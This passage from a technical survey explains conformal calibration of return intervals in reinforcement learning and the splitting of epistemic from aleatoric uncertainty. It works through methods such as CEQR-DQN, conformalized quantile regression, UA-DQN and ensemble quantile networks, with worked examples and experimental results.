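*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) combines most of these ideas in one agent with discrete actions, Calibrated Evidential Quantile Regression in Deep Q Networks (CEQR-DQN). An image-processing layer turns each observation into 1,600 features, which feed two heads. The first, a QR-DQN head, outputs 50 quantiles of the return per action. The second outputs the four evidential parameters for each action at two levels, the 5th and 95th percentiles. Because the distributional target consists of 50 quantiles, the second head has 50 outputs per action for each parameter at each level. With six actions, the quantile head has 300 outputs and the evidential head has 2,400.

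The quantile head minimises the quantile Huber loss plus a calibration loss. If too few targets fall below a quantile, the calibration loss pulls the quantile up towards the targets above it, and if too many do, it pushes the quantile down. An equally weighted second term keeps matching upper and lower quantiles close together. The evidential head has three losses:

- The evidential loss is that of Amini and colleagues with small changes. It uses the pinball loss in place of the absolute error in the penalty and adds $1/\beta$ to the evidence.
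- The calibration loss compares the share of targets between the 5th and 95th percentiles with 90%.
- The interval loss adds the width to a multiple of the distance by which any target falls outside.

Conformal methods usually calibrate on data held out from training, but CEQR-DQN calibrates on its training batches. Its 90% coverage therefore refers to the agent's own targets. These targets capture more of the randomness of later steps than a DQN's single-number target does, but only as much as the target network has learned.

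To choose an action, the agent first averages each action's 50 quantiles to estimate its value. The action's epistemic uncertainty $\psi_{\text{ep}}$ is the width of the interval $\mu_0 \pm \sigma_{\text{evi}}$, averaged over all the outputs for that action, or twice the average $\sigma_{\text{evi}}$. Here $\sigma_{\text{evi}}$ is the square root of the epistemic variance. The aleatoric uncertainty $\psi_{\text{al}}$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The agent can subtract a multiple of $\psi_{\text{al}}$ from the value to avoid risk. It then draws a random value for each action from a normal distribution with variance $\lambda_{\text{ep}}\psi_{\text{ep}}$ and takes the action with the highest draw.

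In the published tests, the weight on $\psi_{\text{al}}$ was zero, so the width of the 90% interval did not affect the choice of action. Exploration depended entirely on the epistemic output, which the loss fails to identify, and on its weight. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 4.2 and 4.0, each with $\psi_{\text{ep}} = 1$, and the draws are independent. With $\lambda_{\text{ep}} = 0.001$, the agent almost never picks the second action. With $\lambda_{\text{ep}} = 0.01$, it picks it about 8% of the time.

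Stutts and colleagues compared CEQR-DQN with UA-DQN, an earlier agent that estimates both kinds of uncertainty with auxiliary networks. They tested both agents on the five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid, with 25 random seeds and 2.5 million frames per game. The table gives the highest score in any episode.

| Game | CEQR-DQN | UA-DQN | $\lambda_{\text{ep}}$ for CEQR-DQN |
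|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 158 | 95 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | 4,481 | 2,457 | 0.01 |
| Freeway | 65 | 69 | 0.0002 |
| Seaquest | 199 | 95 | 0.005 |
| Space Invaders | 4,677 | 2,231 | 0.0005 |

CEQR-DQN scored well above UA-DQN in four games and slightly below it in Freeway, where rewards are scarce and Stutts and colleagues think a simpler model has the advantage. But CEQR-DQN's uncertainty weight varied by a factor of up to 50 between games, while UA-DQN's was 0.2 in every game, so tuning may explain part of the lead. The comparison also uses the best single episode, which is a noisy measure. Stutts and colleagues turned off sticky actions, which make the game repeat the previous action 10% of the time, partly because these random repeats interfered with calibration. This removed a source of aleatoric uncertainty that such an agent should be able to handle.

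The scores are little guide to the quality of the intervals, since Stutts and colleagues did not report how many returns fell inside them. They illustrate out-of-distribution behaviour with a synthetic regression problem that has a single numerical input. A network trained on inputs between −3 and 3 showed moderate uncertainty within that range and much more outside it, and its coverage fell short of the intended 90% because of the unfamiliar inputs. The labels in that problem came from a fixed function plus noise. In reinforcement learning the targets change, and Stutts and colleagues concede that the coverage guarantee "may not hold up" there. They expect coverage to fall substantially if an agent keeps exploring unfamiliar paths.

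*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since used the same losses to choose which stored transitions an agent replays. The method only needs to rank transitions, but if the epistemic output also reflects noise, the agent will keep replaying transitions it has nothing left to learn from.

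## Conformal calibration of intervals for returns

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, sets an interval's width from a trained model's errors on held-out cases, whereas CEQR-DQN uses errors on the training data. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, however poor, and any distribution of errors. But it requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and reinforcement learning data lack this property.

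### Split conformal prediction

The usual version for neural networks is split conformal prediction, which Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, set out for ordinary regression:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ cases.
2. Train the model $\hat{\mu}$ on the training set only.
3. Compute an error score for each calibration case, here the absolute error $R_i = |y_i - \hat{\mu}(x_i)|$.
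4. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for a new case $x$ runs from $\hat{\mu}(x) - q$ to $\hat{\mu}(x) + q$.

With 19 calibration errors and 90% coverage, the rank is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the half-width is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 and the model predicts 4.2, the interval is [1.8, 6.6].

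The proof ranks the new case's error among the 19 calibration errors. If all 20 cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the new label exactly when this rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

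Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ in the rank accounts for the new case. With ten calibration errors and a 90% target, the uncorrected rank is 9, which gives coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. The corrected rank is 10, which gives 10/11, or 91%. With fewer than nine errors, no finite interval can guarantee 90%.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the coverage from any one calibration set may be lower. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) explains that, for continuous errors, the coverage of a fixed calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. With 19 errors, the standard deviation of the coverage is 6.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twelve gives less than 80% coverage. With 999 errors, the standard deviation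 is 0.9 points.

### Conformalized quantile regression

The basic method gives every case the same width, $2q$, so the width cannot warn of an unreliable estimate.

One way to vary the width is to divide each error by a local scale $\hat{\sigma}(x)$ and multiply the resulting $q$ by $\hat{\sigma}(x)$ for the new case. The guarantee still holds if the scale comes only from the training set. The scale could be the standard deviation of an ensemble, but more often a second model learns it from the first model's training errors. Romano and colleagues point out that these errors are too small, because training minimised them. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has errors near zero everywhere, so the second model can learn little from them about where the network will fail on new data.

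Their own method, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a learned lower quantile $\hat{q}_{lo}(x)$ and upper quantile $\hat{q}_{hi}(x)$. The score measures how far a label falls outside them:

$$E_i = \max\big(\hat{q}_{lo}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat{q}_{hi}(x_i)\big)$$

The score is negative when the label is inside the interval. If the quantiles are 2 and 6, a label of 6.5 scores 0.5 and a label of 5 scores −1. The method takes $q$ from the sorted scores as before, then subtracts it from the lower bound and adds it to the upper, which widens the interval if $q$ is positive and shrinks it if $q$ is negative. With $q = 0.3$, [2, 6] becomes [1.7, 6.3], and a narrower interval in another state, [3.5, 4.5], becomes [3.2, 4.8].

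Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 regression datasets, with 20 random splits of each. The table gives their averages for neural networks at a nominal coverage of 90%, with labels rescaled to a mean absolute value of 1.

| Method | Mean width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, scaled errors | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Learned quantiles, no calibration | 1.49 | 88.51% |
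| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

Calibration raised the coverage of intervals built from learned quantiles and narrowed them slightly, even though the uncalibrated network trained on twice as much data. Romano and colleagues suggest that tuning the quantile levels by cross-validation may explain part of this. Without calibration, coverage fell short by only 1.5 points on average, but they cite other work in which coverage fell well below 50% under some settings for quantile networks with a nominal level of 95%.

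A variant calibrates each bound separately, so that the lower bound has its own guarantee. This would suit an agent designed mainly to avoid bad outcomes, but separate calibration raised the mean interval width from 1.40 to 1.58. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that the original method typically gives tighter intervals than another way of combining quantiles with conformal prediction.

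The correction $q$ is the same for every state, so differences in interval width come only from the learned quantiles. If a quantile network outputs a zero-width interval for an unfamiliar state, as it can after training on a single coin toss, calibration widens the interval only to $2q$.

### What reinforcement learning breaks

To apply these methods to a DQN, one would use returns as the labels. But a continuing task never ends, so no recording contains a full return. A 30-step recording omits a fraction $\gamma^{30}$ of the total discount weight, which is 0.1% at $\gamma = 0.8$ but 74% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Calibrating on Bellman targets avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers the targets instead of the returns.

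Successive states also depend on one another. Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, calculate how much this can affect the coverage of split conformal prediction. The result depends on the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$, roughly the number of steps that the process needs to forget where it started. The gap between nominal and actual coverage is at most of the order of

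$$\sqrt{\frac{t_{\text{mix}}\,\ln n}{n}}$$

For a mixing time of 100 steps and 10,000 calibration cases, the bound is 0.30, ignoring constants, which is too large to be useful. Keeping only every $K$-th calibration case improves it to the order of $t_{\text{mix}}/(n \ln n)$, or 0.001 here, but makes the calibration set much smaller. In one of their tests, a random walk around a ring of 20 positions, their rule for $K$ would keep about one case in 370, leaving 27 of 10,000. The rounding in the rank then raises the coverage to about 93%. In their experiments, which also included exchange rates and electricity prices, all versions came close to the nominal coverage when the calibration set was large, so the bound for the unthinned method appears pessimistic.

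*Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (Dai, Wu and Politis, 2026) handles dependence by estimating the distribution of each step given the previous one, then using it to transform the data into approximately independent values. The method assumes a strictly stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour never changes, and an agent that is still learning violates this assumption.

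Changing the policy changes which states occur and which returns follow them. The problem is simplest in a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives its whole reward immediately. *Conformal bandits* (2025) adds split conformal intervals to this setting, assuming exchangeability. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, instead uses data from an old policy to build intervals for a new policy's outcomes, with widths that depend on the situation. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, extend such intervals to sequences of decisions.

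*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) does the same for episodes of fixed length $H$. It weights each calibration episode by the ratio of the probability of its starting state and return under the new policy to their probability under the old one. The usual coverage guarantee holds if these weights $w$ are exact, but coverage can fall short by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|\hat{w} - w|$ if they are replaced by estimates $\hat{w}$.

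These weights are difficult to estimate because they come from a product of $H$ ratios, one for each action. In Foffano and colleagues' stock-control experiments, the old policy acted at random 40% of the time and the new policies between 15% and 65%. At 65%, each ratio can be as large as 0.65/0.4 = 1.625. The product can then reach about 16,500 over 20 steps and 270 million over 40, so a few episodes may dominate the calibration. The standard quantile score also leaves the interval centred on the old policy's returns, so in these experiments the interval had to become very wide to cover the returns of a substantially different policy. Scoring the two bounds separately let the interval move and kept it narrower.

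### Pseudo-returns and replay calibration

Gan and colleagues address all three problems in a method for continuing tasks. It learns the return distribution from training data by the quantile method, and the mean of this distribution is the value estimate $\hat{v}(s)$. For calibration, it replaces each unobserved return with a pseudo-return made of $k$ observed rewards and a sampled tail:

$$\tilde{G}^{(k)}(s_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^k\,\tilde{G}(s_{t+k})$$

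Here $\tilde{G}(s_{t+k})$ is a random draw from the learned return distribution of the state reached after $k$ steps. For example, if $k = 2$, $\gamma = 0.8$, the rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, and the draw is 6, the pseudo-return is $1.5 + 0.4 + 3.84 = 5.74$. If $\hat{v}(s_t) = 5$, the error score is 0.74. Unlike a Bellman target, a pseudo-return keeps the spread of the tail. In the delayed coin toss with $k = 1$, the pseudo-return is $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, like the real return.

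To reduce dependence, the method stores segments of $k$ steps in a replay buffer and calibrates on random samples from it. Two segments drawn at random from many runs are usually far apart in time or from different runs, so the calibration cases are approximately independent.

The sampling is weighted to correct for differences between the calibration states and the states for which the interval is meant. In the theory, the interval is meant for the starting states of new runs, whereas the buffer contains states from every time step. A classifier estimates the probability that a given state is a starting state, and the weight is this probability divided by its complement. If the data come from another policy, the weight is also multiplied by the ratios of action probabilities, but only for the $k$ observed steps. With a maximum ratio of 1.625 per step, the product of these ratios for $k =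 3$ is at most 4.3.

A single random sample would make the width depend on chance, so the method repeats the calibration, 50 times in most experiments, and merges the intervals. With merging parameter $\xi$, each interval has nominal coverage $1 - \alpha\xi$, and the final interval contains every value that lies in at least a share $1-\xi$ of them. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $\xi = 0.8$ and 50 intervals, each has nominal coverage 92%, and the final interval contains every value that lies in at least 10 of them. All 50 are centred on $\hat{v}(s)$, so the final half-width is the tenth largest of their half-widths.

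The merged interval keeps the 90% guarantee if each of the 50 intervals has its stated coverage. It misses a return only if more than 80% of them miss it. On average, at most 8% of them miss, so the probability that more than 80% miss is at most $0.08/0.8 = 10\%$.

### The coverage theorem

For data from the policy of interest, Gan and colleagues prove that, as the calibration set grows, the coverage is at least

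$$1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|\hat{w} - w| - \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{W}_1]}$$

The first loss comes from errors in the sampling weights, averaged over the time steps in the data. The second comes from errors in the sampled tails. $\bar{W}_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true return distributions in the state where that distance is largest, and $L$ is an upper bound on the density of the returns. If the data come from a different policy, the formula is the same but uses the weights for that setting, and the policy that collected the data must have some minimum probability of taking every action in every state.

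Observing more rewards shrinks the tail term, because the learned distribution's errors are multiplied by $\gamma^k$. But a large $k$ requires longer recordings and, for a different policy, brings back the long products of ratios.

The guarantee can be weak even when the learned distribution is quite accurate. Suppose returns are normal, the weights are exact and the Wasserstein error is a tenth of a standard deviation. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $k = 2$, the formula guarantees 67% coverage for a nominal 90% interval. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 5$, it guarantees 62%, and raising the guarantee to 85% would take about 345 observed rewards. These are lower bounds, and actual coverage can be much higher.

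The theorem also requires returns to have a bounded density, which excludes tasks with discrete returns, such as the coin toss. It holds only in the limit, whereas the guarantee of split conformal prediction for exchangeable data holds for any number of calibration cases.

### Coverage and width in the experiments

In the two-state task, the method's coverage was close to the nominal level. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions for 90% intervals with $\xi = 0.8$. In the last column, the data came from a policy with somewhat different probabilities of switching state.

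| Observed rewards $k$ | Same policy: coverage (mean width) | Different policy: coverage (mean width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (7.78) | 87% (7.57) |
| 2 | 90% (8.24) | 91% (8.13) |
| 3 | 91% (8.56) | 92% (8.47) |
| 5 | 92% (9.00) | 93% (8.90) |
| 8 | 94% (9.50) | 94% (9.26) |

Coverage at $k = 2$ is far above what the theorem would guarantee under the earlier example's assumptions. Using more observed rewards made the intervals too wide, and Gan and colleagues recommend $k = 2$ or $3$. The merging parameter $\xi$ mattered about as much as $k$. At $k = 2$ with data from the same policy, lowering $\xi$ from 0.8 to 0.1 raised coverage from 90% to 95% and interval width from 8.24 to 10.21.

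Gan and colleagues selected $\xi$ using simulated runs long enough to give accurate returns. Such returns would not be available in a real continuing task, so coverage there could be further from 90%.

Plain quantile intervals had too low coverage in both this task and the one with a continuous state, while the coverage of the calibrated intervals stayed close to 90% in both for $k$ from 1 to 5. They present this comparison in boxplots, without exact figures. The calibrated intervals kept their advantage in a version of the two-state task with 49 irrelevant binary features added to the state.

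The method also had better coverage and narrower intervals than Foffano and colleagues' method in the two-state task with a horizon of 20 steps. But in this comparison, the older method used weights estimated by regression, which Foffano and colleagues had left out of their own experiments because it had trouble learning the weights when the policies differed greatly.

The hardest test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. The discount factor was 0.99. Both the old and new policies mixed a trained policy with random actions, with a weight on the trained policy of 0.3 in the old one and 0.2 in the new one. Coverage was again near 90% over 50 repetitions, but the intervals varied more than in the synthetic tasks. The baseline was a smoothed distribution of simulated returns, not learned quantiles, so the test does not show how much calibration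 would improve a QR-DQN. The observed rewards also contributed little, because the car receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and after five steps the sampled tail still has 95% of its original weight.

All these tests except the comparison with Foffano and colleagues used the absolute error as the score, so within each run the interval had the same width in every state. The results therefore support the method's coverage but do not show whether width is a useful signal of uncertainty. Gan and colleagues note that their framework also accepts the scores of conformalized quantile regression, which would let the width vary between states.

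### Intervals for states and for actions

These intervals are for the return from a state, $G^{\pi}(s)$, where the policy chooses the first action. A DQN compares actions, so it needs intervals for $G^{\pi}(s,a)$, the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When Gan and colleagues use data from another policy, they learn return distributions for state-action pairs, but they average these over the new policy's action probabilities and calibrate only the averaged distribution.

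The interval for a state's return can be much wider than the interval for one of its actions. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between a safe action that returns 0 and a coin toss that returns +1 or −1. The return from the state is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, so its 90% interval is [−1, 1]. The safe action's interval has zero width. An agent that used the state's interval for both actions would treat the safe action as if it were as risky as the coin toss.

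The method could be extended to actions by calibrating on pairs of a state and the action taken there, with the distance between the pseudo-return and the estimated action value as the error. The guarantee would then average over actions as well as states, but a greedy agent rarely tries most of its actions. If an agent with 18 actions acts at random 10% of the time, an action it never prefers supplies about 56 of every 10,000 cases. Good coverage for the preferred actions could therefore hide poor coverage for this one. Calibrating each action separately would prevent this but leave few cases for the rare actions.

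The agent tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated, so its errors on chosen actions differ from its errors across all actions. An interval with 90% coverage over all state-action pairs may therefore cover less than 90% of the returns that follow the agent's choices. For the interval to cover 90% of those returns, the calibration cases must use actions chosen in the same way.

### Average coverage and corrupted observations

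The conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that 90% coverage holds on average over cases like those in the calibration set, but not necessarily in any particular state. If 5% of states have highly variable returns, an interval could cover 94.7% of returns in the other states and none in these, and still cover 90% overall. Conformalized quantile regression can even out coverage across states, but only as far as the learned quantiles reflect the differences in variability. Dai and colleagues prove that their intervals become valid for each current state as data accumulate, but the proof again assumes a stationary process.

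The guarantee does not cover corrupted observations if the calibration set contains only clean ones. Suppose a camera fault makes the state with the calibrated interval [1.7, 6.3] look exactly like the one with [3.2, 4.8], without changing what the agent does. The agent receives the narrower interval, but the returns still come from the true state. If these returns are normally distributed, with 5% below 2 and 5% above 6, the narrower interval contains only about 49% of them. Calibration cannot detect the error, because the network's input is identical to a clean observation of the other state.

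Weighted sampling doesn't solve this problem either. It can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new observation, but an observation unlike any in the buffer has no such cases. Including corrupted observations in the calibration set restores the average guarantee if the same faults occur equally often in use. Even then, if 5% of observations are corrupted, coverage could be 94.7% on clean observations and zero on corrupted ones.

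Conformalized quantile regression adds the same $2q$ to the width of every interval, whether or not the observation is corrupted. The calibration step therefore does not help flag corrupted inputs. Their intervals can be wider than others only because of the network's quantiles or a local scale, such as the disagreement of an ensemble.

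## Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in the width

The width of an interval for the return combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Several methods estimate the two parts separately, so the agent can use the aleatoric part to avoid risk and the epistemic part to explore or recognise unfamiliar situations.

### The law of total variance

Suppose that each network in an ensemble predicts a distribution for the return $G$, and that the networks' weights $\theta$ are draws from the agent's posterior. The law of total variance splits the variance of their combined prediction:

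$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \theta]\big)$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their predicted means, which are the action values.

If two networks predict means of 4 and 6, each with variance 9, the aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part is 1. The table compares this case with two others, using 90% intervals from a normal distribution.

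| Predicted means | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 9 | 1 | 5.20 |
| 3 and 7 | 9 | 4 | 5.93 |
| 2 and 8 | 0 | 9 | 4.93 |

From the top row to the second, the epistemic variance quadruples but the interval widens by only 14%. Doubling the top row's interval would take an epistemic variance of 31. In the bottom row, the estimated aleatoric variance is zero and the epistemic variance is 6, yet the interval is the narrowest of the three. An agent that requests help when its interval is wide would therefore do so in the top row's noisy but fairly familiar state before it did so in the bottom row's state.

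### UA-DQN

In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) proposed estimating both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with only two networks. Their agent is usually called UA-DQN, for uncertainty-aware DQN. Each network outputs $N$ quantiles of the return per action, as in QR-DQN. The method treats learning these quantiles as Bayesian inference, with a normal prior over the weights and a likelihood that is highest where the pinball loss is lowest. The two networks, A and B, are approximate draws from the posterior. Training pulls each one towards its own random draw from the prior, which keeps them different.

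With $q_i$ for the $i$-th quantile, the two parts are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_i)\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[q_i]\big)$$

The epistemic part is the disagreement about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the spread of the quantiles after averaging over the posterior. They add up to the total variance over networks and quantiles. The estimates from two networks are

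$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(q_i^A - q_i^B\big)^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\big(q_i^A, q_i^B\big)$$

Suppose network A outputs the quantiles (2, 5, 8) and network B outputs (4, 5, 6). The squared differences are 4, 0 and 4, so half their mean is 1.33. Both sets of quantiles have mean 5, so their covariance is the average of $(-3)(-1)$, $0$ and $(3)(1)$, which is 2.

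Network A alone would give an aleatoric variance of 6, and network B alone 0.67. A single network's variance is also too high on average. Each output equals its posterior mean $m_i$ plus an error $e_i$, and the expected variance of one network's outputs is

$$\mathrm{Var}_i(m_i) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(e_i)\big]$$

The extra term is epistemic error that looks like spread in the return. The covariance multiplies A's errors by B's. If the two networks are independent draws, these products average to zero and only $\mathrm{Var}_i(m_i)$ remains, so the estimate is unbiased, given the posterior. A single estimate can still be negative. For example, if B's outputs were (6, 5, 4), the covariance would be −2.

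How noisy the estimates are depends on whether the errors within each network are correlated. If errors are normal and independent across 50 quantiles, the epistemic estimate has a standard deviation of about 20% of its true value. If all of a network's quantiles instead share the same error, the 50 outputs carry no more information than one, and the estimate falls below a tenth of the true variance a quarter of the time. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that outputs of the same network can be correlated, but argue that the correlation disappears in infinitely wide networks. A small test in their appendix suggests that wide networks come close enough to this limit.

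UA-DQN averages the two networks' quantiles to form a shared Bellman target, which Clements and colleagues found to work well in practice. But as in MASURE, a shared target leaves most of the epistemic uncertainty about later rewards out of the estimate.

### Evidence from UA-DQN

Clements and colleagues first tested the epistemic estimate on a bandit problem in which an agent decides from a mushroom's features whether to eat it. Thompson sampling with this estimate worked about as well as two established Bayesian methods, one of them dropout. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart that always started at the centre of its track, and tested them from other starting positions. Only the agent that explored with the epistemic estimate both generalised well and reached near-perfect training scores, but it learned more slowly than the agents that explored by occasionally taking random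 actions.

On four Atari games, an agent used estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to weigh the expected loss from an action against the information it would provide. Over three random seeds and 50 million frames, it outperformed bootstrapped DQN but not QR-DQN, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The test closest to fault detection used a trained agent in one episode of Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The epistemic estimate rose when a forced random action cost the agent a life and when the agent almost missed the ball. It was also very high when a rendering fault hid the ball behind some bricks. One episode is not enough to show how often such a fault would go unnoticed.

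*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, by Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), tests epistemic and aleatoric estimates in grids where the right answer is known. In a deterministic grid of 49 squares, the agent stored transitions from the central square only 1% of the time. The epistemic estimate was high there, while the aleatoric estimate was small everywhere. In another grid, wind had a 20% chance of pushing the agent off a cliff at each step along the edge. The aleatoric estimate was higher at the start of the walk than near the goal, where the agent had fewer risky steps left. The epistemic estimate was higher in squares that the agent rarely reached because it had fallen off first.

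Festor and colleagues also applied the method to records of sepsis patients, simplified to 752 states and 25 drug doses. High epistemic estimates appeared only in states with few visits. All three results concern the ranking of states, not the size of the estimates.

### Ensemble quantile networks

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, used the two parts to decide when a self-driving truck should stop trusting its own policy. The method, EQN, trains ten implicit quantile networks, each with a fixed random prior network added to its output. Each member has its own resampled data and its own targets, so disagreement can pass back from later states. The agent treats a decision as confident only if

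$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big(\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}]\big) < \sigma_a^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big) < \sigma_e^2$$

where $Z_{k,\tau}$ is member $k$'s estimate of the quantile at level $\tau$. If either variance is too large, the truck stops before the intersection. If it can no longer stop in time, it carries on with the agent's choice, since braking in the middle of the intersection could cause a collision.

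The aleatoric formula matches UA-DQN's, but the epistemic one compares only the members' means. If two members predict quantiles (2, 5, 8) and (4, 5, 6), both means are 5, so this formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, while UA-DQN's gives a positive value because the quantiles differ.

| Definition | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of total variance, one distribution per network | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
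| UA-DQN, if the two networks are the whole posterior | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| UA-DQN, if they are two draws from a larger posterior | 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| EQN | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |

The two networks estimate the same action value but different levels of risk. UA-DQN counts this difference as epistemic, the law of total variance counts it as aleatoric when applied to each network's mean and variance, and EQN leaves part of it out. An epistemic variance of zero is correct for choosing the action with the highest mean, but for judging whether an action is safe, it hides that a return of 2 is plausible under network A and not under network B. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries two measures that register such differences: the average Wasserstein distance between the members' return distributions, and the variance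 of their estimates of the mean return in the worst cases.

In experiments by Hoel and colleagues, a 12-metre truck had to cross an intersection where obstacles hid some of the traffic. It could stop, keep its speed or go. The agent earned 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision or near miss. The other cars never braked for the truck, which made collisions more common and differences between agents easier to see. The table shows results in dense traffic, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

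| Agent | Thresholds | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 2$ | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 1.5$ | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 1$ | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | $\sigma_a = 1.5$, $\sigma_e = 1$ | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the improvement over DQN came before the agent used any threshold. The bottom three rows are the best evidence here for keeping the epistemic and aleatoric parts separate. Starting from $\sigma_a = 1.5$, adding the epistemic threshold eliminated the remaining collisions and added 1.7 seconds, whereas tightening the aleatoric threshold instead added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations were rare in training and therefore still had high epistemic uncertainty.

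They tested unfamiliar situations by raising the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions rose sharply with speed. A strict enough threshold prevented the rise, but the truck more often waited until the episode timed out. The threshold prevented the rise only if the ensemble and the scale of the prior networks were large enough. Training took 96 hours, compared with 12 for DQN.

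Both thresholds can be adjusted after training, but they also change the policy. The learned return distribution is for an agent that keeps choosing the action with the highest mean, while the truck may stop at the next step. Some of the variance that triggers a stop may therefore come from collisions that a later stop would have avoided.

### Four requirements for the two uncertainties

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out what separate estimates should achieve:

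1. Epistemic uncertainty about states from the training environment should fall as training continues.
2. During training, an agent that samples actions according to epistemic uncertainty should learn from less data than one that samples according to aleatoric uncertainty.
3. In testing, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
4. An agent that uses epistemic sampling in both training and testing should generalise better than one that uses aleatoric sampling.

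One study added four methods from supervised learning to DQN. Each dropout pass or ensemble network outputs a mean and a spread. The average spread estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Each estimate used 80 dropout passes or 80 ensemble networks.

Deep kernel learning passes the state through a neural network and feeds the resulting features to a separate Gaussian process for each action. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose variance grows with distance from reference points, here 80 learned ones. The method provides only one variance, which Charpentier and colleagues treat as epistemic.

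The evidential method, PostNet, differs from the evidential regression described earlier in where it gets its evidence. It estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a state's features and sets the evidence $n$ in proportion to that density. The final parameters are a weighted average of the network's output $\chi$ and a vague prior:

$$\chi^{\text{post}} = \frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n^{\text{prior}} + n}$$

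With $n^{\text{prior}} = 1$, the network's output has a weight of 99% where $n = 99$ and almost none where the density is close to zero. The regression loss therefore does not have to identify the evidence. But $n$ is not a count of visits, because a density integrates to 1 regardless of how many observations it describes.

The tests used the control tasks CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and LunarLander, with five random seeds. The test that differed most clearly from training replaced the entire state with random noise at every step. Milder tests multiplied the observed state by a random factor, disturbed the actions, or changed physical constants such as gravity and the length of the pole. The table shows which requirements each method met.

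| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel learning | PostNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncertainty falls during training | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Epistemic sampling learns faster | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Higher uncertainty in very different environments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Epistemic sampling generalises better | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

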